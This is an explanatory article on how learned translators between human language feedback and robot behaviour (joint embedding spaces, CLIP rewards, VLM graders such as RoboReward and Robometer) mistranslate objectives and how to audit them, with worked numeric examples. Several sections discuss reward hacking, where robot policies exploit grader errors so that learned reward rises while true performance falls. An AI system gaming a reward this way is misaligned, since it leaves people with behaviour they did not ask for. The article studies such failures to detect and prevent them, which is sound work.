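# How the learned translator between human words and machine behaviour fails, and how it can be audited

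## What the translator is and where it sits in training

Many robots and software agents learn part of their objective from what people tell them. A person watches the machine work and comments in ordinary words, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to suit the comment. Words and motor commands can't be compared directly, so these systems use a learned component, the translator, to map both to representations that can be. If the translator maps a sentence to the wrong aspect of behaviour, the machine learns the wrong objective, even if the person spoke truthfully and every later step of training worked as designed.

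Suppose a robot arm fetching a spoon from the wall of a small kitchen passes low over a hot pan, and the person watching types "move farther from the stove". The computer has recorded the arm's trajectory, the sequence of states (camera images, joint positions) and actions (motor commands) in one execution of the task. A neural network, the trajectory encoder, condenses the trajectory into a fixed-length list of numbers, its embedding. A second encoder turns the sentence into a list of the same length. The person sees neither list. Both lie in one vector space, the joint embedding space, where arithmetic can relate them. A reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour, learns from that arithmetic to give higher scores to trajectories that keep away from the stove. Training then adjusts the policy, the model that chooses the arm's actions, until its trajectories score well, without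 ever giving it the sentence.

Embeddings usually carry their meaning in their direction. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings. It is their dot product, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Two untrained encoders would place sentences and trajectories with no relation to each other. Contrastive training aligns them by raising the similarity of matching pairs and lowering the similarity of non-matching pairs. *DAIL* (2025), a method for agents that follow instructions, takes its matching pairs from recorded trajectories and their instructions, and makes the non-matching ones by drawing other instructions at random from the same data. The choice of pairs matters because, as Liang, Lin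 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, the training labels determine which differences a model learns to preserve, and any other distinction has to come from pretraining or other data.

Researchers disagree about how serious the translator's errors are. Some expect larger models to remove most of them. Others think that the translator is itself a point of failure and that training amplifies its errors. Still others think that good test scores are not enough evidence, and that someone has to examine what the network represents internally before relying on it.

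### Comparative language feedback

The kitchen example comes from *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024). The system it describes accepts comparative sentences, which ask for a change relative to what the robot has just done, such as moving faster, higher, or farther from the pan. The usual alternative is to show a person two trajectories and ask which is better. The answer carries at most one bit of information and does not give the reason. A comparative sentence specifies what should change, and the person needs to watch only one trajectory to give it.

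The translator learns from triples, each made up of two trajectories, A and B, and a sentence describing how B differs from A. The sentence doesn't express a preference, so "Move faster" is a correct label whenever B is faster than A, even if the user wants the robot to slow down. The system therefore learns what words mean in one stage and what a given person wants in a later one, and the first stage can serve many users.

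Yang and colleagues built the triples for their simulations from hand-written features. For Robosuite, a simulated table with a cube and a bottle, they chose the height and speed of the arm's end, its distance from each of the two objects, and how well it lifted the cube. For Meta-World, where a simulated arm presses a button, they used height, speed and distance from the button. They wrote a short list of sentences for each direction of each feature and had GPT-3.5 expand the lists to 629 sentences for Robosuite and 660 for Meta-World. They recorded 448 trajectories in Robosuite and 324 in Meta-World, using policies trained on randomly weighted mixtures of the features. The encoders never take the features as input, but every sentence in the data is about one of them.

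Write φ_A and φ_B for the embeddings of the two trajectories and ψ_l for the embedding of the sentence l. The alignment loss for one triple is

−log σ( ψ_l · (φ_B − φ_A) )

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference φ_B − φ_A is the step in the space that leads from A to B. If the sentence embedding points along that step, the dot product is large and positive, the sigmoid comes close to 1 and the loss is near zero. If it points the other way the loss is large. Over many triples, the sentence "move higher" settles in the direction in which trajectories shift when they get higher.

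Training could also shrink this loss by making all the embeddings longer, since that increases the magnitude of every dot product that already has the right sign. A norm penalty prevents this by adding to the loss when a trajectory embedding is longer than 1 or a sentence embedding's length differs from 1. Yang and colleagues started the sentence encoder from T5, a pretrained language model, because learning language from scratch would have taken far more triples than they could collect. They first trained the trajectory encoder with T5 held fixed, then trained the two together.

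The finished space supports two uses. The simpler one improves a trajectory directly: given φ and a sentence, the system searches a stored set of trajectories for the one whose difference from φ best matches ψ_l, plays it, and asks for another comment. The more ambitious use learns what the person wants. It adds the sentence to the trajectory, which gives the point

φ̂ = φ + ψ_l

and treats this point as the embedding of an improved trajectory. Nobody has recorded such a trajectory, and possibly no arm could perform it. It stands for "what you just did, but farther from the stove".

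The reward model r, a small neural network, then learns from the inferred preference for φ̂ over φ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired choices, the probability that a person prefers one option to another is the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards. The explicit term of the reward loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the person prefers φ̂ to φ. An implicit term accounts for the other things the person could have said. Someone who mentions the stove, but not speed or height, presumably cares most about the stove at that moment. So the system samples other sentences from its stock, adds each to φ, and trains the reward model to rank φ̂ above all the resulting points. In simulation, the two terms together worked better than either alone. The journal version of this work, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative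 Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), puts an adjustable weight on the implicit term.

### A small case in which the translation is right

A simplified embedding space might have only two axes, speed and distance from the pan. Both are measured from an average trajectory, so negative numbers mean slower or closer than average. Real embedding spaces have many more dimensions, and none are labelled. In the simplified space, a correct translator places "move farther from the pan" at (0, 1), "move faster" at (1, 0) and "move slower" at (−1, 0).

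In an example training triple, A lies at (0.6, −0.5), B lies at (0.6, 0.3), and the sentence is "farther from the pan". The arm moves equally fast in both but stays farther from the pan in B. The step from A to B is (0, 0.8). If the encoder places the sentence at (0, 1), the dot product is 0.8, the sigmoid of 0.8 is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the encoder had placed it at (0, −1), the loss would have been 1.17, and training would have reversed the vector. The dot product would have been 0 and the loss 0.69 if the encoder had placed the sentence on the speed axis.

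Now a user watches the arm perform the trajectory at (0.6, −0.5), fast and close to the pan, and asks it to move farther from the pan. The imagined improvement is at (0.6, 0.5), with the speed unchanged. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the two axes, as Hirota and colleagues assume when they choose which trajectory to show next, and that both weights start at zero. The reward difference between the imagined trajectory and the real one is then exactly the weight on distance, so the explicit term can only raise that weight. For the implicit term, suppose the system samples "move faster" and "move slower" as the sentences the user did not choose. Ranking the imagined trajectory above both alternatives raises the weight on distance again, while their effects on the weight for speed cancel. One gradient step of size 1 takes the weights from (0, 0) to (0, 1).

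This reward can score trajectories the user has never seen. A quick pass near the pan, (0.7, −0.3), gets a reward of −0.3, and a slower, wider one, (0.1, 0.6), gets 0.6. The model predicts a 0.71 probability that the user would choose the wider pass. Speed does not affect the reward because the user's feedback gave information only about distance.

The starting trajectory cancelled out of the explicit term, leaving only the sentence vector. With a linear reward, the direction the translator assigns to a sentence becomes the direction of the reward, so a vector that leaned slightly towards slowness would have put weight on speed as well. The reward model also learns partly from points where no real trajectory lies. For example, adding "move faster" to the original trajectory gives (1.6, −0.5), which has length 1.68, while the norm penalty keeps real trajectories within a length of about 1.

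### How well it worked

Yang and colleagues tested the translator on trajectories and sentences held out of training. They counted a triple as correct if the dot product of the sentence embedding with the step from A to B was positive. Accuracy was 84.9% in Robosuite and 82.9% in Meta-World, where guessing would give about half. When they froze T5 and trained only the trajectory encoder, accuracy fell to 76.3% and 73.4%. The trajectory encoder could not match the general-purpose language model's original sentence embeddings as well. Adapting T5 to the task removed more than a third of the errors, but the translator still got about one held-out triple in six wrong.

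Ten people then used the method with a real arm, the spoon and the pan. The researchers trained a new space for this task on 321 trajectories and 496 sentences, using three features: speed, distance from the pan, and success at picking up the spoon. Each participant answered 20 queries by typing a comparative sentence (the language method) and 20 by choosing between two trajectories (the comparison method). Half the participants started with each method. They rated the language method 23.9% higher, averaged over the attributes in the survey, and spent 11.3% less time per query with it, including typing. Nine participants called the language method time-efficient, and one said the same of the comparison method. However, eight found the comparison method convenient, while six found the language method convenient. Ratings of the language method dipped between the fifth and the tenth query, which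 Yang and colleagues attribute to the small sample or to users becoming less lenient.

The study shows that the whole chain can work for ordinary users in a small, well-covered setting. It provides less evidence about how the reward would affect a policy. The learned reward only had to pick the best trajectory from a stored set, and the participants rated that trajectory. No policy was trained against the reward, so the study did not test whether training would lead to odd behaviour that the reward overrates. Yang and colleagues also state that the model is limited to feedback about objects seen in the pretraining data. If a user asked the arm to keep away from a glass that appears in no triple, T5 would still return a sentence vector, as it does for any string, but no training example would have tied that vector to the glass.

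Hirota and colleagues later improved the choice of queries by showing people the trajectory expected to be most informative. Ten further participants rated this version 8.31% higher on average than random querying. However, *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025) concludes that giving accurate verbal feedback can be more onerous than ranking a few candidates. Its users described a gait for a four-legged robot and could then keep prompting a language model to refine it, but the further comments often failed to improve the gait. The translator in that study was a prompted language model, not a trained joint space, so the result concerns the burden of putting a preference into words more than it concerns the alignment loss.

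### Other places to put the translation

A simpler design skips comparisons and uses the similarity between an instruction and the current camera image directly as the reward. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CLIP, a pair of encoders that learned a joint space from images and their captions. The instruction describes a finished state, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the reward at each moment is the cosine similarity between the instruction's embedding and that of the rendered scene. This is attractive because nobody has to collect robot data or feedback, but the meaning of the task then depends entirely on associations CLIP learned from captioned pictures. *LaGEA* (2025) extends the idea to feedback by placing images, the instruction and a verbal comment on the last attempt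 in one space, and rewarding the agent for moving towards both the goal and the comment.

Other systems fine-tune a vision-language model (VLM), which takes text together with images or video, to grade executions. A single network receives the recording and the instruction and outputs a grade. *Robometer* (2026) returns three judgments: how far the task has progressed, whether it has succeeded, and which of two executions is better. RoboReward gives each finished episode a mark from 1 to 5. These models learn from failures as well as successes, and Robometer's training set has more than a million trajectories from 21 robot platforms. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets annotators name the criterion themselves. In a task of moving toast to a plate, people compared 295 pairs of trajectories under 41 different labels, and the reward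 model learned to score a trajectory on whichever label it received as text. Such a grader can use far more context than a dot product can, but it has no separate sentence vector to extract and compare with the intended meaning.

In a vision-language-action model (VLA), the translation happens inside the policy, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions without an intermediate score. A misunderstanding first shows up in the robot's movement, and an observer may be unable to tell whether the model mistook the word, failed to find the object, or executed the motion badly. VLAs accept instructions but do not yet replace the other designs for correcting a robot because, as Torne and colleagues note, current VLAs cannot adapt to verbal feedback in context the way language models do. Their own method trains the policy on text labels paired with scores from the reward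 model, so the reward model's errors enter the policy's training data.

Work since 2024 has either modified the shared trajectory-language space or used alternatives to it. *TacStyle* (2026) deliberately orders this space. For a robot folding cloth, it arranges styles along a line from loose to tight, so that each request for "more tightly" moves the behaviour a step in the same direction. So far it has handled only one axis of preference at a time. Torne and colleagues avoid a dedicated space, because somebody must first train it, and use the pretrained representations of a VLM instead. *QuickLAP* (2025) also argues against relying on large paired datasets. It combines a physical correction, such as a push on the controls, with a spoken remark, and a language model outputs which features the remark concerns, how their weights should change and how certain this interpretation is. *Flexible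 Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) also uses an explicit list of features, which verbal corrections can extend, generalize or mask. A person can read such a list without the interpretation that a direction in an embedding space needs. However, a preference has to fit the listed features, or a language model has to supply the missing one.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), from a group that overlaps with the one behind comparative language feedback, is the most direct test of a shared space. Its reward is the dot product of a trajectory embedding and the embedding of an instruction such as "pick up the larger cube". In training, the larger cube always had the same colour within a given task. A model trained on picking and placing chose the right trajectory in 95.3% of new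 picking comparisons with the familiar colours, but in only 60.0% when the colours were swapped. The researchers then supplied a reason with each preference ("the cube is larger") and split every trajectory embedding into a part along the reason's embedding and a remainder. They trained the first part to account for the preference and the remainder to stay neutral. Accuracy with swapped colours rose to 82.0%. This suggests that a shared space can represent the right distinction, but ordinary preference training did not reliably produce it.

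### Where a wrong objective can come from

Suppose that after all this the arm still passes over the pan. The person may have given mistaken feedback, such as typing "stove" when they meant the kettle, or complaining about distance when the speed alarmed them. Accurate feedback can also mislead. The implicit term in comparative language feedback assumes that people mention what matters most, so it will overweight a minor annoyance if someone mentions that first.

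Mistaken translation is a different failure, in which the person says what they mean but the encoders assign the sentence a direction that stands for something else, or for the right thing mixed with something else. The cubes are a clear example. A simulator produced the preferences, so they were correct by construction, the instruction explicitly named size, and the model fitted its training comparisons almost perfectly. The mistake was in what the learned trajectory embedding represented.

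Finally, the optimization can fail even when the reward is sound. The search for high-scoring behaviour can stop too early or keep returning to the same behaviours. Yang and colleagues saw the second problem in their simpler procedure, which improves a trajectory one comment at a time. Because the procedure keeps no memory of earlier comments, it could alternate between good trajectories without ever reaching the best one, and more accurate encoders would not have fixed this.

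A policy can train effectively and earn a high score without doing what the person asked. The fault then lies in the score, not the optimizer, though this case is easy to misclassify. If the person's words were right, the fault is a translation error that became visible only because the optimization was strong enough to expose it.

Mistaken feedback, translation errors and optimizer failures can all produce the same bad trajectory, but they need different remedies. Clearer questions help with mistaken feedback but don't correct a misplaced sentence vector, and a better optimizer can make a translation error worse. To find out which stage failed, an engineer has to test each one while holding the other two fixed. Using a simulated user with a known reward removes doubt about the feedback. Scoring recorded trajectories of known quality tests the translator without training a policy, and running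 the optimizer on the true reward tests the optimizer alone.

### The usual checks

Held-out accuracy, the most direct check on the translator, shows whether the encoders or the grader handle new examples of the type they trained on. The new examples normally share the objects, features and accidental regularities of the training examples, which is how a model could score 95.3% on the cubes while relying heavily on colour. An average can also hide a feature that the translator has not learned at all. If sentences about the five Robosuite features were equally common, a translator that got four of them right 93.6% of the time and guessed on the fifth would reach the same 84.9% that Yang and colleagues report. Their measure also counts only the sign of a dot product, so a sentence vector that mixes in a neighbouring feature still counts as correct as long as the intended feature dominates.

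For models that score progress through a task, developers often report the rank correlation between the score and elapsed time on successful recordings, reasoning that a robot doing well gets closer to the goal with every second. A score that measured only elapsed time would pass this test perfectly. Liang and colleagues describe a robot that is told to wipe away a stain, sweeps a rag across the table and stops with the stain still there. A score that follows motion or time still rises. Correlation with time does not show how the score behaves when progress stalls or reverses, or whether it depends on the instruction at all. Accuracy on final outcomes does not show these things either. In the benchmark that accompanies the survey, RoboReward was good at identifying completed executions, but its smaller version detected only 4.4% of the moments at which a robot lost progress.

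Downstream success, the third common check, trains a policy on the learned reward and counts how often it completes the task. Rocamonde and colleagues describe evaluating the trained policy against a known true reward as the most popular method in the literature. Downstream success tests what users care about, but it also depends on the learning algorithm, the starting policy and the control system, so a good or bad result may have little to do with the translator. A success rate also leaves out what happened in the failed attempts. *CriticHack* (2026), which trains robot policies against fixed reward models, concludes that neither a reward model's overall accuracy nor the policy's success rate after training shows whether the policy has learned to act on the wrong object. It recommends testing the reward model on coherent failures of exactly that type, compared with other attempts by the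 policy to be trained, and tracking outcomes during training with a measurement that does not depend on the reward.

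## The view that better models will remove the errors

One response to a mistranslation is to treat it like any other mistake a neural network makes. A vision-language model that can't tell crossed arms from hanging arms lacks an ability, and developers have added many such abilities with larger models, more data and better-worded prompts. On this view, the translator needs no separate auditing discipline, and developers should measure its accuracy, train a better one and measure again.

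Rocamonde and colleagues (2023) attributed the failures they saw to known limits of the models of the day, such as weak spatial reasoning and trouble with unrealistic images, and expected larger and more capable models to overcome most of them. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), Baumli, Baveja and colleagues similarly concluded that as these models improve, developers may be able to train agents for many goals without adapting the reward model to each environment. Neither paper claimed that checking would become unnecessary or that ordinary accuracy tests would be enough. Rocamonde and colleagues called independent monitoring crucial, because a description may leave out part of what the person intends and the model may generalize from it poorly.

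### Similarity as a reward

The original example is the CLIP reward of Rocamonde and colleagues. Plain similarity between a sentence and an image depends on everything in the image, including the robot's pose, the floor and the lighting. They proposed goal-baseline regularization to discount features unrelated to the goal. The user writes a second sentence, the baseline, describing the scene in its default state. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot", and the difference between the two sentence embeddings should isolate the kneeling.

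Write g, b and s for the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the image, each scaled to length 1. Let proj(s) be the point closest to s on the straight line through b and g. The reward is

R = 1 − ½ ‖ α·proj(s) + (1 − α)·s − g ‖²

where the double bars denote length and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the regularization. With α = 0 the formula reduces to the cosine similarity, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their dot product. With α = 1 only the image's position along the line from baseline to goal affects the reward.

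A made-up space with three axes shows the effect. The baseline is at (1, 0, 0), the goal is at (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the third axis represents an unusual background. An image of a standing robot on a plain background lies at (1, 0, 0), and an image of a kneeling robot on an unusual background lies at (0.64, 0.48, 0.6). Both have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the goal, so they get the same plain reward. With α = 1, the background no longer affects the reward, which stays at 0.8 for the standing robot but rises to 0.998 for the kneeling one.

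The method works only to the extent that the line between the two sentences captures what distinguishes the goal. Rocamonde and colleagues could not be sure that it did, so they tuned α, and most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1. If CLIP barely distinguishes two poses, no projection can restore the difference.

They first tested the reward on two standard control problems. Agents learned CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart, but failed at MountainCar, in which a car has to reach the top of a hill, when the simulator drew the scene in its usual abstract style. CLIP's reward peaked in roughly the right place but gave little usable guidance on the way there. After the researchers added realistic textures to the car and the mountain, agents succeeded every time for most values of α. Appearance also affected a simulated humanoid learning to kneel, which succeeded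 in 36% of trajectories with the original graphics, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% once the researchers had also moved the camera. This fits the view that better models will remove the errors, since a model trained on a wider range of images might have worked with the original scenes. But the researchers got these results by changing the scene to suit the translator, which is easy in a simulator and much harder in a real home.

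The main experiment tested the humanoid on eight poses, using the plain similarity. One of the researchers watched 100 trajectories per pose and counted a trajectory as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the time steps. Kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits all reached 100%. Hands on hips reached 64%, while standing on one leg and crossing the arms stayed at 0%. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this humanoid because its feet are round, so that failure may have nothing to do with translation. Hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish them from it. Further tuning of the prompts and training settings did not improve the results much.

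### What larger models achieved in 2023

Rocamonde and colleagues repeated the kneeling task with four CLIP models of different sizes. They measured each model's agreement with human labels by the EPIC distance, which for a task of this kind equals √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the model's reward and a label marking each state as kneeling or not. The distance is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 when reward and label are unrelated. It shrank smoothly as the models grew, but the trained behaviour changed abruptly. The three smaller models produced no successful kneeling, while the largest had a 100% success rate over two training runs. A developer could therefore expect a larger translator to be more accurate, but could not have used the distance to predict the model size at which the robot would learn to kneel.

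Baumli and colleagues found a similar trend in Playhouse, a simulated home in which an agent finds, lifts and moves objects. Their reward function compared the image with the goal sentence and with sentences for other achievable goals, turned the similarities into probabilities, and gave a reward of 1 if the probability of the right goal passed a threshold. Growing the model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made it better at recognizing successes in recorded trajectories, and agents trained with the larger models earned more true reward on held-out tasks. The researchers also found that, on an emulated Android phone, prompts of the form "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" worked better than "Open [TASK]". They suggest that CLIP handles descriptions of a finished state better than commands because it learned from captions.

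They also looked for reward hacking, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. They found a systematic gap between the two rewards, but no such reversal "within the training budget". This is good evidence that the reward could guide one learning algorithm, starting from a random policy, for as long as they ran it. It provides little evidence about a longer run or a stronger search, either of which could reach behaviours that the agent never tried. The test also concerns average reward, and an agent can improve on average while earning part of its score from failures that the model accepts. Ending each episode at the first reward also limited such gains, because an agent could not collect the same false reward repeatedly. Rocamonde and colleagues left robustness under optimization to future work.

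Other researchers blamed the type of model more than its size. CLIP-style contrastive training can produce a "bag-of-words" representation, which captures a person and a hat but not that the person is wearing the hat. In *FoMo rewards*, Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues (2023) instead fed the frames of a trajectory to a large language model and used the probability it assigned to the instruction as the reward. Correct executions scored higher than reversed ones, motionless ones and executions of a different task. However, they did not train a policy on this reward, so no agent was searching for behaviour that would score highly without following the instruction.

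### Teaching a grader what failure looks like

By 2026 the best evidence for the view came from vision-language models fine-tuned to grade robot videos. Training a grader requires examples of failure, but most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures by changing the instructions paired with videos from Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of about a million demonstrations. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and none if it was to clean the pot. One language model described each video and planned alternative instructions, another wrote them, and the first rejected any that were inconsistent. Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos short, before the task was finished. Natural failures came from RoboArena, a set of real-world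 policy evaluations in which people had scored each attempt.

This gave 45,072 training examples. On the grader's five-point scale, 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed, 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement, and 5 means it met every requirement. Lee and colleagues chose five levels over a plain success signal because, in simulation, policies trained faster with a learned progress score. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, with 4 and 8 billion parameters (4B and 8B), and left the image encoder unchanged.

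The benchmark compares 22 models on 2,831 episodes with human-verified marks. It scores them by mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mark and the correct one.

| Model | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
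| GPT-5.2 | 0.887 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, not fine-tuned | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.903 | 0.993 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

Targeted data clearly helped, since a model small enough for a laboratory to run itself beat every frontier model in the comparison. The evidence on size and general progress is mixed. In the older Qwen2.5-VL family, the error fell from 1.607 at 3 billion parameters to 0.991 at 72 billion, but Qwen3-VL did not improve between 8 and 30 billion. GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5, which did worse than GPT-5 mini. The general-purpose models all date from 2025, so the ranking doesn't show how much their successors have improved.

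GPT-5 mini had an advantage on this benchmark because it planned the altered instructions and checked the marks, and the human verifiers could read its reasoning. On RoboArena, where people had set the marks, it did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL 8B did before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced the 8B model's error by 9% on RoboArena, compared with 25% on the whole benchmark. Some of the larger gain may come from learning what manufactured failures look like.

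The kind of data mattered more than the amount. When Lee and colleagues trained the 4B model on RoboArena and the unaltered successes, without the manufactured failures, its overall error was 1.450. The same model's error was 1.032 without any fine-tuning, so thousands of extra examples had made it a worse grader. Its error on RoboArena hardly changed, which means the model did not learn to recognize failures elsewhere from real failures on one robot platform.

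No model excelled on all tasks. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of any model, 0.395, on one set of picking and stacking tasks, but its error was 1.491 on a set in which the robot moves objects without grasping them. RoboReward 8B's error ranged from 0.100 to 1.394. A developer who knows only a model's average error can't tell whether to expect a low or high error on a new robot.

Lee and colleagues looked more closely at Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data and intended for judging progress. When the task was to pull out a drawer, the model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot whose gripper had slumped beside the handle with the drawer still shut, and 2 to a robot that had opened the drawer. It also gave full marks for moving a toy monkey onto a towel when the gripper was still holding the monkey in the air. Asked to describe the videos, the model named the objects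 correctly, but it reported a firm grasp and a pull in the first case and a completed placement in the last. Lee and colleagues suggest that it fills in a typical course of events from partial evidence. On the optimistic view, the model tracks small movements poorly and better video models should fix this, but in both false successes the robot did what usually comes just before success.

A robot arm then learned two tasks with DSRL, a method that adjusts a pretrained policy through reinforcement learning. When a person judged each attempt, success rose from 5% to 75% at moving the monkey and from 10% to 90% at opening the drawer. Success reached 50% and 80% when RoboReward 8B was the judge, and 10% and 45% when Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so RoboReward's drawer result is only two successes below the human judge's. In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found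 a correlation of 0.83 between a grader's accuracy on held-out episodes and the success of policies trained on its scores. Those graders were a base model and its successive training checkpoints, which differed mainly in how much training they had received, so the result may not carry over to graders that have learned different things.

### Learning from failures nobody has graded

A failed attempt is hard to grade frame by frame, because progress may rise, stall and fall again. *Robometer* therefore sets no progress target for ungraded failures, and trains its model only to judge that a success at the same task is better. For a successful demonstration, the progress target is the fraction of the video that has elapsed. The model also learns to give zero progress to a video paired with another task's instruction, and falling progress to a video that partly runs backwards, as if the robot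 were undoing its work. Both videos in a comparison have eight frames, so that the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

The datasets that include failed attempts supply about 13% of the training trajectories, and nearly three quarters of those trajectories come from simulators. In one simulated dataset, the researchers produced failures by replaying successful demonstrations with random noise added to every action. The noise may make the arm drop a cup or miss it, but is unlikely to make it move smoothly to the wrong cup, so the model has to learn about that case from the mismatched instructions.

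The researchers tested Robometer on recordings from laboratories and scenes absent from its training data. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the scores put failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order, 0 if the order is unrelated and −1 if it is reversed. A version trained only on progress reached 0.31. Adding comparisons between videos raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. RoboReward's 4B and 8B models reached 0.50 and 0.47. The correlation between score and elapsed time, a common check, stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 for all three versions of Robometer, so it would have shown almost no difference between the worst and the best.

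Another variant replaced the pretrained vision-language model with a smaller network without that pretraining. Its τ was 0.01, no better than chance. This supports the claim that broad pretraining gives a translator something that robot data alone does not, although the networks also differed in size and design. The full model also guided real-robot training better than RoboReward did, where RoboReward often gave the highest scores for picking up the wrong object.

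Some of the remaining errors seem to come from gaps in the data. The researchers expect Robometer to miss rare or unusual failures, and they propose larger and better-curated failure collections. Other errors occur because the model receives only video, so it can't detect a weak grip or excessive force until the effect becomes visible. A larger model would have the same problem because its input would still lack this information, so the remedy is another sensor.

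### Accepting only confident judgments

Developers can also reduce the harm from errors without improving the model. For example, *VLAW* is a method for training robot policies partly on imagined attempts. A learned video simulator generates the attempts, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL judges whether each one succeeded, and the policy learns to imitate the accepted ones. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the judge accepted too many failures when it answered yes or no. They therefore accepted an attempt only if the judge assigned "yes" a probability above 0.8, and compared the two rules on 40 attempts that they had labelled by hand.

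| | Plain yes or no | "Yes" above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 15 | 10 |
| Successes rejected | 7 | 12 |
| Failures accepted | 8 | 2 |
| Failures rejected | 10 | 16 |

Of the 23 attempts accepted under the plain rule, 8 were failures, compared with 2 of the 12 accepted under the threshold. The judge's overall accuracy rose only from 25 correct decisions to 26, because the threshold also rejected five more genuine successes. The stricter rule is worthwhile when a simulator can produce 500 more attempts per task, but it would be less so if a person had to spend several minutes setting up each one.

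*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) gives a reason to prefer this kind of mistake. In its experiments, false positive rewards (high scores for behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction) harmed learning more than missed successes did. It recommends giving a reward only once, and only when the match between trajectory and instruction passes a high threshold. This rule removes false positives in which the model has low confidence, but an attempt still passes if the model mistakes the wrong cup for the right one with high confidence.

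### What the view predicts

If translation errors are ordinary capability limits, new generations of general-purpose models should make fewer of them without special training for each robot. They should also get better at fine distinctions, such as whether a monkey is on the towel or just above it. One weak generation would be little evidence against this view, but it would be strong evidence if models kept improving at other visual tasks and did not make fewer grading errors. Practice on some kinds of failure should also help with others. If developers had to discover each new kind in a trained robot and then collect examples of it, that would count against the view.

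The view also implies that a grader that wrongly accepts one in ten failed attempts on a representative test should still accept about one in ten while a policy learns from its marks. If that share rises during training, the policy is finding the grader's mistakes, and a test on recordings made before training will understate how often they occur. A sufficiently capable grader may resist this too, but a defender who gives that reply can no longer claim that ordinary accuracy tests are enough for the graders people use now.

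Ranking graders by their accuracy on held-out recordings should also give the same order as ranking the policies they train, even when the graders come from different developers and learned from different data. If two graders had equal accuracy but very different effects on a policy, the test would have missed something important. The same would be true if examining a grader's internal representations exposed a fault that further behavioural tests confirmed.

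## The view that the translator is a separate point of failure

A translator can be accurate on average and still supply the wrong objective. An accuracy test weights each kind of behaviour by how often it occurs in the test recordings, but policy training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the translator scores a behaviour too highly, and that behaviour occurs in one recording in a thousand, the error barely lowers the translator's average accuracy. Yet a policy trained on those scores may end up producing that behaviour most of the time.

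People who hold this view agree that better models make fewer mistakes. But they think a falling error rate is not enough, because the harm depends on whether training can lead to behaviour that the translator still misjudges. They therefore want developers to test the translator separately, paying most attention to behaviour it scores too highly.

### A leaking translation

This example uses invented numbers and the two axes from the kitchen case, speed and distance from the pan. A correct translator places "move faster" at (1, 0). Suppose the arm tended to cut across the stove when it moved fast, so the faster training trajectories also passed nearer the pan. A typical pair labelled "move faster" then differs by (0.4, −0.3). The encoder places the sentence at (0.8, −0.6), where it partly means "move nearer the pan".

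The encoder can learn a mistranslation even if every label is correct and training works well. On the typical pair, the alignment loss is 0.51 with the correct vector and 0.47 with the leaking one, which points exactly along the step between the two trajectories. Because the leaking vector has the lower loss, training on such pairs pushes the encoder towards it.

A linear reward learned from this sentence points the same way, with a weight of 0.8 on speed and −0.6 on distance. Of two equally fast trajectories, the one at (0.5, 0.5), well clear of the pan, scores 0.10, and the one at (0.5, −0.3), nearer the pan, scores 0.58. The correct reward would give both 0.50, since the user asked only for speed. If the user then asked the arm to stay farther from the pan, and both comments counted equally, the combined weights would be (0.8, 0.4), so the request for speed would have cancelled more than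 half of the request for distance.

Held-out accuracy would probably not reveal the error, because the test that Yang and colleagues used checks only the sign of the dot product. For the correlated change (0.4, −0.3), the dot product is 0.50, so the pair passes. Only a pair that breaks the correlation can reveal the leak. If the second trajectory is faster by 0.3 and farther from the pan by 0.5, the dot product is 0.24 − 0.30 = −0.06, and the pair counts as a mistake. When the second trajectory is faster, the leaking vector fails only if the increase in distance is more than four thirds of the increase in speed. Recordings in which fast trajectories pass near the pan would contain few such pairs.

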